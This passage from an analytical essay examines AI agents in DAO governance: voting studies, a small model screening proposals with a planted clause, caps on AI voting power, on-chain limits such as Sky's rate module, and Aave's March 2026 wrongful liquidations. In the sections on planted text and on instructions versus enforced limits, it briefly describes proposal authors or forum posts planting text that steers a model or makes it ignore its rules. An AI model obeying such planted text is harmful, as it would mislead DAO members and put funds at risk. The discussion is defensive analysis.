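In the largest test, *DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,383 proposals that eight major DAOs, including Aave, Uniswap and Lido, had already voted on. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Its tools fetched the proposal and the votes, measured the mood of the forum, tracked how voting unfolded, and looked up the token's price and the money deposited in the service. The researchers instructed the model to pick the option that would most help the organization's long-term growth.

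The agent chose the winning option 92.5% of the time, compared with an average of 76.6% for human voters who had voted at least five times. Capponi and colleagues conclude that such an agent could stand in for an average voter.

Much of that gap comes from how the researchers measured it. They counted every proposal once for the agent's figure but every voter once for the human figure, so proposals with many voters weigh more heavily in the human figure. When they weighted votes by tokens, the averages were almost equal, at 0.912 for the agent and 0.908 for people.

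Most of the votes were also easy to predict. In the median proposal, the winning option had 99% of the voting power. On the 156 proposals where the winning option had no more than 60%, the agent picked the winner only 54.2% of the time, little better than a coin toss. A single delegate is most likely to change the outcome in these close votes.

Capponi and colleagues also ran the agent with only the information available when each proposal opened, and agreement fell by less than one percentage point, to 91.7%. The tallies it could otherwise see therefore probably explain little of its high overall score. The score is more likely high because most proposals that reach a vote are routine and pass, so a model can do well by recognizing them. Some of the older results may also have been in its training data.

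Even perfect agreement with a DAO's decisions wouldn't show that an agent's votes were good. If a few large holders with 95% of the voting power approve a payment to their own company, an agent that opposes it loses a point. An agent that copies DAOs will also copy their mistakes, including the ones that made people want AI delegates.

The researchers looked for independent evidence in the token's price. After yes-or-no proposals to change something, the price rose in 45.9% of cases where the DAO sided with the agent, and in 45.7% of cases overall. They took this as a sign that the agent's choices made economic sense. But the agent had agreed with the DAO on 99.1% of those proposals, so the two figures could hardly have differed. Prices within three days of a vote are also a poor guide to long-term growth. A better test would be to follow funded projects for a year or two and check whether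 they delivered what they promised.

### Small models as judges

In *The Cognitive Penalty*, Rizvi (2026) tested whether a small model could screen proposals against a DAO's constitution. He planted a known fault to avoid the problem of copying past votes. Small models interest DAOs because the people who run a network can each run a copy on their own hardware, without depending on an AI company.

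Rizvi took ten proposals that the Optimism DAO had passed and made a copy of each with an added clause. The clause let Optimism's foundation take back tokens from wallets that hadn't voted for six months. This violates the DAO's property rules, but the clause presented it as a sustainability measure. Rizvi also included a real, disputed proposal to buy back tokens. Qwen-3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, judged each of the 21 texts 40 times, for 840 runs in all. For half the runs on each text, its reasoning mode was on, so it wrote out intermediate steps before answering.

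| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Upheld the sound proposals | 100% | 75.5% |
| Struck down the altered ones | 100% | 68.5% |
| Gave no valid answer (all runs) | 0% | 26.7% |
| Average time | 12.8 seconds | 226.4 seconds |

Rizvi's results support a narrower claim than his conclusion that reasoning makes small models worse at this job. The planted clause fooled the reasoning model in only 3 of 200 runs. Nearly all its other failures were runs that ended without a valid answer, which could happen when it used up its 8,000-token output limit. When it did produce a verdict on an altered proposal, it was right in 137 of 140 runs. A higher limit or an instruction to be brief might recover many of the lost answers, though Rizvi didn't test either.

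The perfect score with reasoning off also needs some caution, because the 200 runs on altered proposals all contained the same clause and so tested only one trick. A simple search for the words "reclaim tokens" would have caught it too. The three failures are worrying because the model reported about 95% confidence when the clause had fooled it, much the same as when it was right. A DAO therefore couldn't use the model's reported confidence to decide which verdicts a person should check.

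The delay of nearly four minutes matters less for voting than Rizvi suggests, because a delegate with several days to vote can easily wait that long. He worries that traders could exploit the delay, which is a real concern for an automatic veto.

### Trust, planted text and shared mistakes

Kitzler and Haslhofer warn that an agent confined to a DAO's own data can miss changes in the wider economy, and that people who trust it too much will miss them too. For example, such an agent might endorse keeping the treasury in a stablecoin, a token meant to hold a steady price, on the day its issuer's bank fails. If nearly all members follow the agent's advice, the human vote adds little protection. A DAO can check for excessive trust by planting a few flawed summaries in a trial and counting how many members notice.

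Proposals pose a different problem, because the person asking for money writes the text the model reads. Rizvi's clause hid a harmful rule in friendly language. An applicant can also address text to the model to steer its verdict. Karim listed this among Cybergov's risks and said he hadn't decided how to handle it. Treating the proposal as evidence rather than instructions helps, as does checking that the code to be executed matches its description. Neither catches everything, so a person still needs to read any proposal for a large payment.

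Using several models may help, but only if they make different mistakes. Karim argued that three models, each right more than half the time, would do better as a jury. If each is right 60% of the time, a majority of the three is right 64.8% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 60% when they all make the same errors. If a planted sentence cuts each model's accuracy to 40%, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time, even if their errors are still independent. Hundreds of personal agents running on one model could also all cast votes based on the same misreading.

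Research on delegation among humans gives mixed guidance. Xia and colleagues cite a proof by Kahng and colleagues that no delegation method based only on voters' local knowledge can both improve on direct voting in some cases and guarantee never to do worse. Later work found that delegation is unlikely to do worse under more realistic assumptions. But in experiments by Campbell and colleagues, people delegated two to three times as often as theory predicted, and the group did worse than if everyone had voted.

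### How 4% of the tokens can decide a vote

Low turnout makes these errors more dangerous. Suppose a DAO has 100 million tokens, and only 15 million are used in a vote. An AI delegate casts 4 million votes for the proposal. Human voters cast the other 11 million, 6.5 million against and 4.5 million for. The proposal passes by 8.5 million to 6.5 million, although 59% of the human vote opposed it.

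The delegate has 4% of all tokens but 27% of the votes cast. To defeat it, opponents would have needed more than 7.5 million of the 11 million human votes, or about 68%. If 60 million tokens had taken part and people had split in the same proportions, the delegate would have lost by more than 6 million votes. The delegate's votes can also help a proposal reach its quorum. If the quorum were 12 million, the human votes alone would not have met it.

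Shreves similarly warns that, at 15% turnout, an attacker would need about 7.65% of the supply to control a vote. That is 51% of the tokens voted, if the attacker's tokens are already part of the 15%. An attacker who instead buys tokens from people who never vote would raise turnout, and would need more than 15% of the supply if every existing voter opposed them, but far less if those voters were split.

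### Capping AI voting power

One response is to cap the combined share of voting power that AI agents can hold. Xia and colleagues call this "bounded influence", and found that no current DAO enforces it.

A cap's effect depends on its size and on what it is a percentage of. A cap of 5% of all tokens would not have affected the delegate in the example, which held only 4%. A cap of 10% of the votes cast would have counted only about 1.2 million of the delegate's tokens, and the proposal would have failed by 6.5 million to 5.7 million.

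Enforcing the cap is harder, because operators can evade it the way they can defeat quadratic voting. An operator could spread 4 million tokens over 40 wallets and present each wallet as a different person. The cap would then restrict only operators who declare their agents. Xia and colleagues point out that a cap requires a reliable way to tell AI voters from human ones, which requires proof that each identity is unique. No current standard guarantees this. Even a perfect identity check would not stop a verified person from copying an AI's recommendation onto their own ballot.

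Limits on an AI agent's voting power work better when whoever supplies the votes sets them. Arbitrum's members could cut Event Horizon's voting power to 100,000 ARB because the votes came from their own treasury, and the Web3 Foundation decided how much DOT each agent received. But neither could stop someone from buying tokens and running an undeclared agent.

### The six questions for advice and delegation

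The table gives assessments of a member's vote on an ordinary proposal, cast first with AI advice and then through each of the two delegates. The people at risk include borrowers and other users who hold no tokens.

| Question | Advice, then a human vote | Cybergov | Event Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable party | Partly: the supplier can answer for the advice, but no one person answers for the result | Yes: its developer publicly accepted the role | Yes: the team that ran the pool |
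| Mandate | Partly: only if members approved the tool and its criteria | Yes: a delegation to a system with published directives | No: members had approved a pool for human voters |
| Record | Partly: depends on whether the tool saves its sources and model version | Partly: the files are public, but the test is whether an outsider can reconstruct a vote | No: a delegate couldn't tell where to find its votes |
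| Explanation | No: voters owe nobody their reasons | Partly: it publishes reasons, but no panel can rule on them | Partly: members questioned it, but only after the change |
| Override | Yes: members can reject the advice | Partly: anyone can request a new vote, but it has to come in time | Partly: members cut its future votes, not its past ones |
| Remedy | No | No | Partly: it lost most of its voting power, but that compensates nobody |

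AI advice does well on override only if members sometimes reject it. Jansen and Verdot say that in their middle step, accountability stays with the community. That is too vague to answer the first question, since a borrower who loses money can't hold a whole community to account. Ordinary DAO votes have the same weakness, so it isn't a reason to refuse AI advice.

Cybergov looks better on paper than many human delegates, who may publish no reasons for their votes. Event Horizon had an identifiable team and, as far as one critic could see, had done no harm, but it lost most of its votes because it had changed the job without asking. A DAO that wants to try an AI delegate could define the job in the delegation, including who or what may cast the votes, and give the delegation an expiry date. It could also require the operator to put down a deposit, as Ines did, which users could claim against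 if a careless vote harmed them.

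## Agents that act within limits fixed by vote

When a lending DAO wants to change its interest rate the same day a market turns, a vote takes too long, even with AI delegates. Its members therefore have to authorize changes before anyone knows what the new rate should be, which they can do by voting on limits instead of on each change.

### One vote, many actions

The members first vote on a mandate, which sets out a task, who may carry it out and the limits on how they do so. The agent then watches the market and proposes an action whenever it finds a reason to act. A smart contract checks each proposal against the limits and either executes or rejects it. The members vote again only if they want to change the mandate.

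This works only if the contract, rather than the agent, has the authority to act. An agent with the treasury's private key could send money without going through the contract. In a sound design, the agent's own account can only submit requests to the contract.

In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) argues that the goal should be to delegate as much as is safe rather than to give software as much discretion as possible. Members who would never give an agent control of a whole treasury might let it spend $10,000 a month.

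Suppose the lending DAO lets an agent adjust the rate borrowers pay and move spare cash among three approved accounts. Its members could limit the agent in six ways.

| Limit | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Change the loan rate or move cash among the three accounts, and nothing else | How much and how often |
| Amount | Move at most $50,000 at a time | Twenty transfers in an hour |
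| Range | Keep the rate between 2% and 20% | A jump from 2% to 20% |
| Step size | Change the rate by at most one percentage point at a time | Ten changes in a row |
| Waiting time | Leave 24 hours between changes | A slow climb over several weeks |
| Expiry | Stop after 90 days unless members renew the mandate | Anything the other limits allow until then |

Each limit leaves a gap, so working systems combine several.

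### Sky's rate module

Sky, formerly MakerDAO, issues the stablecoins USDS and DAI. Borrowers lock up collateral and pay a "stability fee" on the stablecoins they borrow, while savers who deposit stablecoins earn a savings rate. Until 2025, Sky could change these rates only through executive votes, which it held every other week. According to an account that the risk-analysis firm Block Analitica wrote with Sky, waiting for a vote in a volatile market could lead to larger rate changes, which were hard on borrowers and savers. Holding extra votes between the regular ones took a lot of work.

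Sky's solution was the Stability Parameter Bounded External Access Module, or SP-BEAM. This smart contract can write new rates, and it accepts requests only from addresses that Sky's governance has approved. ChainSecurity's *Code Assessment of the SP-BEAM Module Smart Contracts* (2025), a security audit, describes how the module handles a batch of new rates. The module first checks that it is not paused and that the required waiting time since the last batch has passed. For each rate, it then checks that the new rate is within the allowed range and that the change is no larger than the allowed step. If so, it brings the interest owed up to date at the old rate and then writes the new one.

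Sky (2025) put the launch settings to its token holders in a vote dated April 17. The settings covered 13 rates and a single approved caller. The stability fees on eight types of collateral and the Sky Savings Rate could move between 2% and 30%. The older Dai Savings Rate and the fees on three "allocator" vaults, which supply stablecoins to Sky's affiliated projects, could go down to zero. No rate could change by more than four percentage points at once, and the caller had to wait 16 hours between batches of changes. Raising a rate from 2% to 30% therefore takes seven changes and six waits, or at least four days.

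All the rates share one waiting time, which ChainSecurity flagged as a possible problem. Raising a savings rate costs Sky money, while raising a stability fee brings money in and makes the system safer. If the caller raises a savings rate at 9 a.m. and market conditions worsen at noon, the caller can't raise stability fees until 1 a.m. the next day, even though doing so would reduce the risk.

Governance can also halt the module without the 18-hour delay that applied to most changes Sky's voters approved at that time. That delay would have given the caller time to submit another batch or two. The halt still needs votes, because ChainSecurity expected it to work through an emergency proposal, which must have more tokens voting for it than any other proposal. Its speed therefore depends on how quickly large holders respond. The halt also leaves the rates where they are, so undoing a bad change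 takes another vote.

The design doesn't require the caller to be an AI. Block Analitica describes a process in which an adviser proposes a change on the forum, a facilitator reviews it, an approved operator sends the transaction, and Sky announces the result. The contract accepts the transaction only from an approved operator, but it can't verify that anyone proposed, reviewed or announced the change. Sky could give the operator's job to an AI agent without rewriting the module. SP-BEAM is thus good evidence that on-chain limits can operate in a large financial system, but it provides little evidence of how an AI agent would behave within them.

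The module can affect more than Sky's own users. Spark, a lending and savings project linked to Sky, proposed matching the rates on its stablecoin savings vaults to the Sky Savings Rate, which was 4.75% at the time and could change through SP-BEAM. Under that proposal, a bad rate change at Sky would directly affect Spark's savers.

### How small steps add up

An agent that may raise a value by up to 3% every three days can raise it by about 34% in thirty days. It can make ten increases in that time, and each applies to the value already raised by the earlier ones, so the value ends up at 1.03 to the tenth power, or about 1.34, times where it started.

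To get the general rule, call the starting value x₀ and the largest permitted step r, written as a fraction. After one step the value can be x₀ × (1 + r). The second step multiplies that result by (1 + r) again, and so on. After *n* steps the highest possible value is

xₙ = x₀ × (1 + r)ⁿ, where n = T / c, rounded down

Here *T* is the length of the period and *c* is the waiting time between steps. If the agent can take its first step immediately, *n* is one higher, and the thirty-day increase in the example becomes 38%. Over a year, the same limit allows 121 steps, which can raise the value to almost 36 times the original.

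SP-BEAM's steps are in percentage points, so they add instead of compounding. A rate that starts at x₀ can reach x₀ + n × s after *n* steps of size *s*, up to the top of the range. Adding raises a rate more slowly than compounding in the long run, but it can raise a low rate more sharply at first. For example, a four-point step takes a 2% rate to 6%, which triples the interest borrowers pay.

A separate limit on the total lets members cap the overall change while still allowing the agent large steps. If they limit a value's rise to 3% per step and 10% in thirty days, the agent can take three full steps when needed, then has room for only about 0.7% more until the period ends. With a step limit alone and ten steps available, members would have to keep each step below 0.96% to hold the total to 10%, and the agent couldn't make a 3% change on a day when one was needed.

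Upshift's *Risk and Security Model* describes such a total limit in use. Upshift runs investment vaults, and its contracts limit how far each call can change the recorded value of a vault's assets. They also limit the sum of the changes within a window, which lasts 24 hours by default. Upshift measures that sum against the value at the start of the window, so changes inside a window don't compound. But the sum resets to zero when the window ends, so an operator could use the whole allowance just before the reset and again just after it, if the limit on each call permits. A window that always covers the previous 24 hours would prevent this.

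Even a limit on total change per period only slows an agent that keeps raising a value. At 10% per thirty days, the value can still triple within a year. Only an absolute ceiling, or an expiry date that forces members to reconsider, puts a final bound on the value.

Limits on amounts can mislead in a similar way. Spark limits how much it can put into an outside investment by setting a maximum allowance and a daily rate at which the allowance refills. Spark members considered a proposal to cut the maximum for one investment from 50 million tokens to 25 million, while raising the refill from 10 million a day to 100 million. Starting from a full allowance, the most that could be deposited in the first day would have risen from 60 million to 125 million, although a voter who looked only at the maximum would have thought the limit was getting tighter.

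### Instructions and enforced limits

A contract that rejects any rate change above four points enforces the limit whatever led the model to request the change. Writing "never change a rate by more than four points" in the agent's prompt would be much easier, but it works only as long as the model reads the instruction correctly and follows it. The model may make an arithmetic mistake, or someone may plant text in a forum post that causes it to ignore the rule.

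A prompt also can't stop someone who bypasses the model. Krebs on Security (2026) reports a warning by Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, that some people who run agents with OpenClaw had left its control page open to the internet, where an outsider could read every credential the agent used. A thief with the agent's key can act without the agent, but an on-chain limit applies to whoever has the key, so the thief can do only what the agent could have done.

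One advantage of prompts is that they can express rules a contract can't check. A language model can interpret "Don't raise fees just before a holiday unless the collateral is in danger", but that rule would be hard to put into code. A DAO can use both prompts and contracts, as long as its safety doesn't depend on the prompts.

### A trial in office software

Direct tests of such limits are rare, and the most detailed one comes from ordinary business software. In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, Sohail and Haider (2026) built a layer between a language model and a program for managing clients, tasks and invoices. The layer uses "typed action contracts", which are unrelated to blockchains. Each contract specifies what information a single action needs and in what form, who may perform the action, and which part of the company's own software carries it out.

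When a user makes a request, the model receives only the actions that this user may perform. It picks one and fills in the details, which the layer checks before the action runs. If a user asks to update John's phone number and there are three clients named John, the layer returns all three names and prompts the user to choose one. Some multi-step workflows need a person to confirm them.

Sohail and Haider tried 25 tasks, many of them designed to cause trouble. Some came from users without permission, some left out required details, and others involved records in the wrong workspace. They ran each task with GPT-4o-mini, once with the layer's safety checks on and once with them off.

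| | By hand | AI, checks off | AI, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 25 | 17 | 23 |
| Unsafe actions carried out | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Tasks that needed a person's help | 25 | 0 | 8 |
| Average time for a routine action | 81 seconds | 4.5 seconds | 6 seconds |

The times for work by hand come from industry benchmarks, and its perfect score looks like an assumption.

The checks added about a second and a half to each routine action, but the model finished more tasks with them on, partly because they gave it better error messages. When told that an email address and a phone number were missing, the model asked the user for them and finished in one round. With the checks off, it received only a general failure notice and guessed, which took three rounds. People also helped with eight tasks when the checks were on and none when they were off, so the software doesn't account for all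 of the higher score.

Both unsafe actions changed the wrong client's records. In each case the user had permission and the request was in the right form, so the company's own software accepted it. These errors matter most for a DAO, because a smart contract would also let them through. The contract can check that a payment goes to an approved address, but it can't detect whether the agent has mixed up two approved addresses.

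In 25 tasks, the model took two unsafe actions without the layer and none with it, which is too small a difference to estimate how much safer the layer makes the model. Sohail and Haider argue that repeating the test would add nothing because some of the checks are fixed rules in code, which will block a forbidden action every time. That is true of permissions but not of unclear names, where the layer asked for clarification in three cases out of four. GPT-4o-mini is also a weak model by current standards, and a better one might have picked the right person more often without help.

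The test also doesn't show whether enforced limits work better than instructions, because both conditions used the same prompt. Finding out would require writing the limits into the prompt in one condition and enforcing them in code in the other.

### AgentBound's checkpoint and receipts

Some rules depend on circumstances. For example, an agent may have permission to spend $5,000 on advertising, but its owner may still want to see any new campaign before it starts. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose AgentBound, a checkpoint for such cases that comes after the usual access check and before the agent acts.

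Three sets of rules apply to each action. The first is the agent's delegated authority, such as its spending limit. The second is a "constitution" that the owner has written and signed, which covers, for example, when to ask a person. The third comes from the service that would carry out the action and describes its effects, including whether anyone can reverse it. Each set gives a verdict of permit, review or deny, and the strictest verdict applies. If the delegated authority permits the advertising campaign but the constitution requires a review, the campaign waits for a person's approval. If any of the three sets denies an action, a person's approval cannot override the denial.

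AgentBound then issues a receipt that lists the action, the exact version of each set of rules, the separate verdicts and the outcome. The agent signs the receipt first, then the AgentBound service signs both the receipt and the agent's signature. Any later change to the receipt would invalidate the signatures. An auditor with the receipt, the public keys and those versions of the rules can rerun the decision and check whether the verdict is the same.

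This is a better record than a ledger entry, which shows only what happened. It still can't prove that the information behind the decision was true. If the agent reported the wrong risk category, the auditor's rerun would use the same wrong category and reach the same verdict.

For agents that work on a schedule, Kaul and colleagues separate long-term permission from the power to act. The owner signs a "standing delegation" with a maximum scope, a timetable and an expiry date. This delegation alone doesn't let the agent act, so before each run the system uses it to create a short-lived permission tied to the latest version of the owner's rules. If the owner tightens the rules on Tuesday, the new rules apply to Wednesday's run without the owner having to reauthorize the agent.

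Kaul and colleagues have designed a benchmark for AgentBound but have not published results, so the case for the system rests on its design. They acknowledge that it depends on well-written rules, secure keys and an agent that cannot bypass the checkpoint. A DAO that used AgentBound would also have to trust whoever runs the checking service, whereas an on-chain limit runs on the blockchain with the rest of the DAO's rules. A DAO could use both, with a contract capping the amount and a checkpoint applying the rules that need context.

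### What limits miss

An agent can do a lot of damage without breaking a limit. ChainSecurity classed SP-BEAM's callers as only partly trusted, and noted that a bad caller could set any rate within the allowed range and might profit. It could, for example, deposit money just before raising the savings rate.

Suppose savers hold $1 billion, and a rogue caller raises their rate from 2% to 30% as fast as the launch settings permit. The first step costs Sky about $73,000 over the following 16 hours, compared with about $511,000 for a single jump to 30%. By the end of the four-day climb, Sky has lost about $1.5 million, compared with about $3.1 million for the jump. After that, it loses about $770,000 a day either way. The step limit therefore prevents most of the loss if someone responds on the first day, but only about half if nobody responds until the fourth.

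Bad data can lead an honest agent to the same result. If a faulty price feed shows a collateral token crashing, the agent may raise the token's fee to the maximum, and the contract will accept the change because the maximum is allowed. Gong points out that an agent may depend on an outside model, a data supplier and a wallet operator, and that the people it acts for need to know whether every important step stayed within their mandate. The contract checks only the last step. Limits can also rely on outside data. Spark proposed setting the rate on one savings vault at the rate paid by Aave, another lending service, plus a margin within a range fixed by vote. If Aave's rate were wrong, the permitted range would move with it. Aave's own automated limits didn't prevent a series of wrongful liquidations in March 2026.

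Some actions do harm only in combination. If Sky charged borrowers 8% and paid savers 5%, the caller could cut the fee to 4% and raise the savings rate to 9% in one batch. Both changes would be exactly four points and both results would be within range, but Sky would go from earning three points to losing five. The checks ChainSecurity describes apply to each rate separately, so they wouldn't catch this, but a limit on the gap between the two rates would.

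A permitted action can also interfere with another part of the system. ChainSecurity found that a caller could set the rate for a type of collateral that Sky had not finished adding. The transaction to add the collateral would then fail, blocking a change that voters had approved. Sky fixed this before launch. It also fixed a flaw that let a caller get around the step limit by listing the same rate twice in one batch. With a ten-point limit, the first entry could raise a rate from 10% to 20% and the second from 20% to 30%, and each would pass the check.

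The people who set the limits may not understand them. ChainSecurity gave the example of a rate at 10% with a new range of 12% to 14% and a maximum step of one point. Each setting looks reasonable, but in the first version of the code the caller could not have changed the rate at all, because no single step would bring it into the range. Sky fixed this by measuring the step from the nearest edge of the range. The caller can now move the rate directly from 10% to 13%, a three-point change despite the one-point limit.

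Ordinary members are less likely than auditors to notice this. SP-BEAM's settings were one of nine items in the April 2025 vote, alongside payments to delegates and 5 million USDS for another project. An earlier poll had authorized the module, but the text of the final vote listed the waiting time as 57,600 seconds and the step as 400 basis points, without mentioning that a rate could go from 2% to 30% in four days. That statement would have been more useful to members than the settings, and any DAO could require a similar one in its proposals.

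Someone also has to control changes to the limits. ChainSecurity's *Sky Permissioned Action System* describes a later Sky framework in which approved actors can adjust the limits of other systems, within limits of their own and after a timelock. A DAO could use such a framework to widen an agent's powers gradually. Letting the same agent control both the rate and the limits on it would defeat the purpose.

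### The six questions for bounded action

The table compares what on-chain limits provide by themselves with what Sky built around them. The decision is a change to one interest rate, and the people at risk are token holders, borrowers and savers.

| Question | Limits alone | SP-BEAM |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable party | No: the contract recognizes an address, which may belong to anyone | Partly: governance approves the operator, but the launch vote identified it only by address |
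| Mandate | Yes: the limits are exact enough to break | Yes: a vote fixed the range, step and waiting time |
| Record | Partly: the ledger shows the change but not the reasons or data behind it | Partly: a forum proposal comes before each change, but the contract doesn't require one |
| Explanation | No | Partly: a facilitator reviews each proposal beforehand, but no panel hears complaints afterward |
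| Override | Partly: the contract blocks what is outside the limits, and nothing else | Partly: voters can halt the module quickly, but not reverse a change quickly |
| Remedy | No: a cap on losses pays nobody back | No: none of the listed safeguards compensates borrowers or savers |

Limits define an agent's mandate very well, so a forum can easily recognize a breach, but they help little with almost everything else. Because the contract prevents most breaches, the cases that reach the forum will mostly be actions that the limits allowed. For those, the forum needs a person to question and a written purpose to judge the action by, such as "keep the stablecoin at one dollar without losing money".

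A DAO can use the limits to decide how large a deposit to require from the operator. In the example with $1 billion in savings, suppose voters halt the module just before a second bad step becomes possible and approve a return to the old rate at the same time. The bad rate lasts 16 hours until the halt and another 18 until the correction takes effect, which costs about $155,000. If no operator will deposit that much, the members can halve the cost by reducing the step to two points.

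## The wrongful liquidations on Aave in March 2026

Aave, one of the largest lending services on any blockchain, also lets software change some of its settings within limits that its token holders have approved. On March 10, 2026, a newly authorized program made its first change, lowering the price Aave used for one collateral token by 2.85%. The change complied with the program's limits, but within two minutes, outside traders' bots had seized collateral from 34 accounts whose loans had been sound.

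### Liquidation and the price cap

A borrower on Aave deposits collateral worth more than the loan. Aave discounts the collateral's value as a safety margin and divides the result by the debt, which gives the position's health factor. When the health factor falls below 1, anyone can liquidate the position by repaying debt on the borrower's behalf and taking collateral worth that amount plus a bonus. Liquidation protects the people whose money Aave lends out.

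The collateral was wstETH, a token that represents ether locked up to help secure Ethereum. The rewards build up inside the token, so its value slowly rises, and by March 2026 it had reached about 1.229 ether. The borrowers owed WETH, a token worth one ether. Because the two prices normally move together, Aave lets people borrow heavily against wstETH in a setting called E-Mode, and some leave themselves only a thin margin before liquidation.

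If an attacker could make wstETH's exchange rate jump, they could borrow against value that didn't exist. The DAO therefore approved a price cap in February 2024, as BGD Labs' *[ARFC] BGD. Correlated-asset price oracle (CAPO)* (2024) had proposed. BGD Labs was the firm that maintained Aave's code. The cap follows a simple formula:

highest accepted rate = snapshot ratio + growth per second × seconds since the snapshot

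The snapshot ratio is the exchange rate on a past date. If the reported rate is above the cap, Aave uses the cap instead. The cap has to grow faster than the wstETH exchange rate normally does, so the gap between them widens as the snapshot ages. In *[ARFC] Dynamic Calibration of CAPO Parameters via Risk Oracles* (2025), Chaos Labs, a firm the DAO paid to manage risk, warned that an attacker could by then inflate the rate by as much as 9% before reaching the cap. It proposed having software refresh the snapshots.

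### A rule-based program

This software, which Aave's documents call a "risk agent", was a rule-based program, not a learning system. Under the method that Chaos Labs published, the program reads the snapshot ratio from a smart contract as of a date usually 7 to 14 days earlier, and sets the growth rate with formulas, fixed thresholds and up to 90 days of past data. In Chaos Labs and BGD Labs' *[ARFC] Chaos Risk Agents*, the "agents" are smart contracts that check a recommendation and apply it, while a separate program off the blockchain calculates it. Outsiders can't inspect that program's code, so the published method is the best evidence of how it works.

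Like Sky's rate module, the case is therefore better evidence about the limits and the people around an automated system than about how an AI model would behave.

### Permission and track record

The DAO approved the idea in July 2025 with 778,000 votes and approved the framework of agent contracts in November with 687,000. Two security firms had audited the framework. LlamaRisk, the DAO's other risk-management firm, supported both proposals. It warned in July that a cap set too low would undervalue people's collateral, but it described the harm as people being able to borrow less.

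The July proposal let the snapshot ratio change by at most 5% every 14 days. The limit was 3% every three days by the time of the final authorization, the *Risk Agents maintenance proposal*. That proposal covered 14 collateral tokens and also limited changes to the growth rate, but it listed no limit on the snapshot's date.

Chaos Labs' other programs had updated Aave's ceilings on deposits and loans 140 times by May 2025, according to Chaos Labs' *[ARFC] Supply and Borrow Cap Risk Oracle Constraint Specification* (2025), which cited this record as a reason to extend the system. Chaos Labs' *February 2026* (2026) lists 242 more updates in that month, to deposit and loan ceilings, interest rates and the settings for one family of tokens. None came from the price-cap program, which had not yet started running.

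The record also had faults that the totals don't show. In February, an interest-rate program lowered a rate setting when heavy borrowing should have raised it, and the setting stayed below its published minimum for more than 125 hours, according to LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* (2026).

### March 10

The authorization took effect that morning. About two hours later, at 11:46 UTC, the program updated the cap on wstETH.

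The stored snapshot ratio was about 1.1572, and nobody had changed it for over a year. According to Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem*, the program calculated that it should be about 1.2282, the exchange rate seven days earlier. That would have been an increase of 6.1%, but the limit was 3%, so the ratio rose only to 1.1919. The snapshot's date had no such limit, so the program set it to seven days earlier as planned.

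The formula now started from 1.1919 and added one week's growth, about 0.002, for a cap of roughly 1.1939. Since the true rate was about 1.229, Aave began to undervalue wstETH by 2.85%. Aave's price for wstETH fell from $2,534.76 to $2,462.77 while the price of WETH stayed the same, according to LlamaRisk's *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026).

For example, a borrower with $100,000 of debt and collateral that counted for $102,000 after the discount would have had a health factor of 1.02. After the update, the same collateral would have counted for $99,093, so the health factor would have fallen to 0.991 and anyone could have liquidated the position. A borrower who started at 1.03 would have stayed just above 1.

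Bots carried out 47 liquidations in about two minutes. The liquidations hit two Aave markets, Core and Prime, because both used the same price feed for wstETH. LlamaRisk noticed the unusual activity within minutes and alerted the other firms working for Aave. The limit on borrowing wstETH was then cut to one token in each market, since a borrower could otherwise have taken out undervalued wstETH against too little collateral. Chaos Labs paused the program's updates at 13:13 and corrected the price with BGD Labs at 15:53. The price had been wrong for four hours and eight minutes, but nearly all the harm occurred in the first two minutes.

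### What the borrowers lost

The wrong price hurt borrowers twice, because it exposed them to liquidation and also made the liquidation more expensive. The collateral a liquidator receives is

wstETH received = WETH repaid × (price of WETH ÷ price of wstETH) × 1.01

where 1.01 includes the 1% bonus. For repaying 100 WETH at the correct price, a liquidator would have received 82.2 wstETH. At the wrong price it was 84.6, which was really worth about 104 WETH. The liquidator's gain was therefore almost 4 WETH instead of 1.

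In all, liquidators took about 10,938 wstETH and gained about 499 ETH. About 382 ETH of that came from the wrong price, and the rest from bonuses. LlamaRisk put the borrowers' total loss at $1.03 million. The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026) reported a combined loss of $26 million, but that is roughly the debt the liquidators repaid. The borrowers lost about that much collateral, but their debt also fell by about the same amount.

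Chaos Labs stressed that Aave had incurred no bad debt, meaning loans worth more than their collateral. That is good for lenders, but it doesn't measure harm to borrowers.

### How a safety limit contributed

The 3% limit was meant to stop a faulty or hijacked program from raising the cap too far. It held the ratio down, but the cap depends on both the ratio and the date. The table compares three ways the update could have gone. The true exchange rate was about 1.229.

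| Update | Snapshot ratio | Snapshot date | Resulting cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the program intended | 1.2282 | Seven days earlier | About 1.230, just above the true rate |
| As it happened | 1.1919 | Seven days earlier | About 1.194, well below the true rate |
| No update at all | 1.1572 | More than a year earlier | Above the true rate, but too loose |

Accepting the full increase or rejecting it entirely would have been harmless. According to Rekt's *Aave*, an anonymous account in a trade publication, the program looked up the limit and submitted the largest increase allowed. Without that feature, the program would have submitted 1.2282, which the contract would have rejected.

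The partial increase would also have worked if the program had paired 1.1919 with a date roughly four months back, because the formula would then have added enough growth to reach the intended cap. Chaos Labs has since promised to calculate a matching date whenever the ratio can't reach its target in one step.

Tightening the limit made the error worse. Under the original 5% limit, the ratio would have reached 1.2151 and the cap about 1.217. Aave would still have undervalued wstETH, but by just under 1%, and only borrowers with a health factor below about 1.01 would have been at risk.

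A limit on the result of an update would have protected borrowers better than limits on its inputs. The contract could have rejected any update that put the cap below the current exchange rate. When a member suggested pausing liquidations after a suspicious fall in price, Chaos Labs urged caution, arguing that the cap must sometimes sit below the reported rate to block a manipulated one. That is true when an attacker pushes the rate up toward a cap that hasn't moved. On March 10, the rate was steady and the update moved the cap, so a check made only during updates could have caught the error without weakening the defense against manipulation.

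### The argument over testing

Chaos Labs wrote that it had operated the system that produced the update and accepted "the responsibility that comes with it". It maintained that the design was sound and the failure was a narrow edge case. It said that its simulations and checks had supported thousands of safe updates, and that a 6.1% correction would never arise in normal upkeep because wstETH's rate moves by less than 0.1% a week.

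LlamaRisk replied that the 3% limit was a known, fixed property of the contract. Anyone who had run the update on a copy of the blockchain or compared the new cap with the current rate would have seen the price fall.

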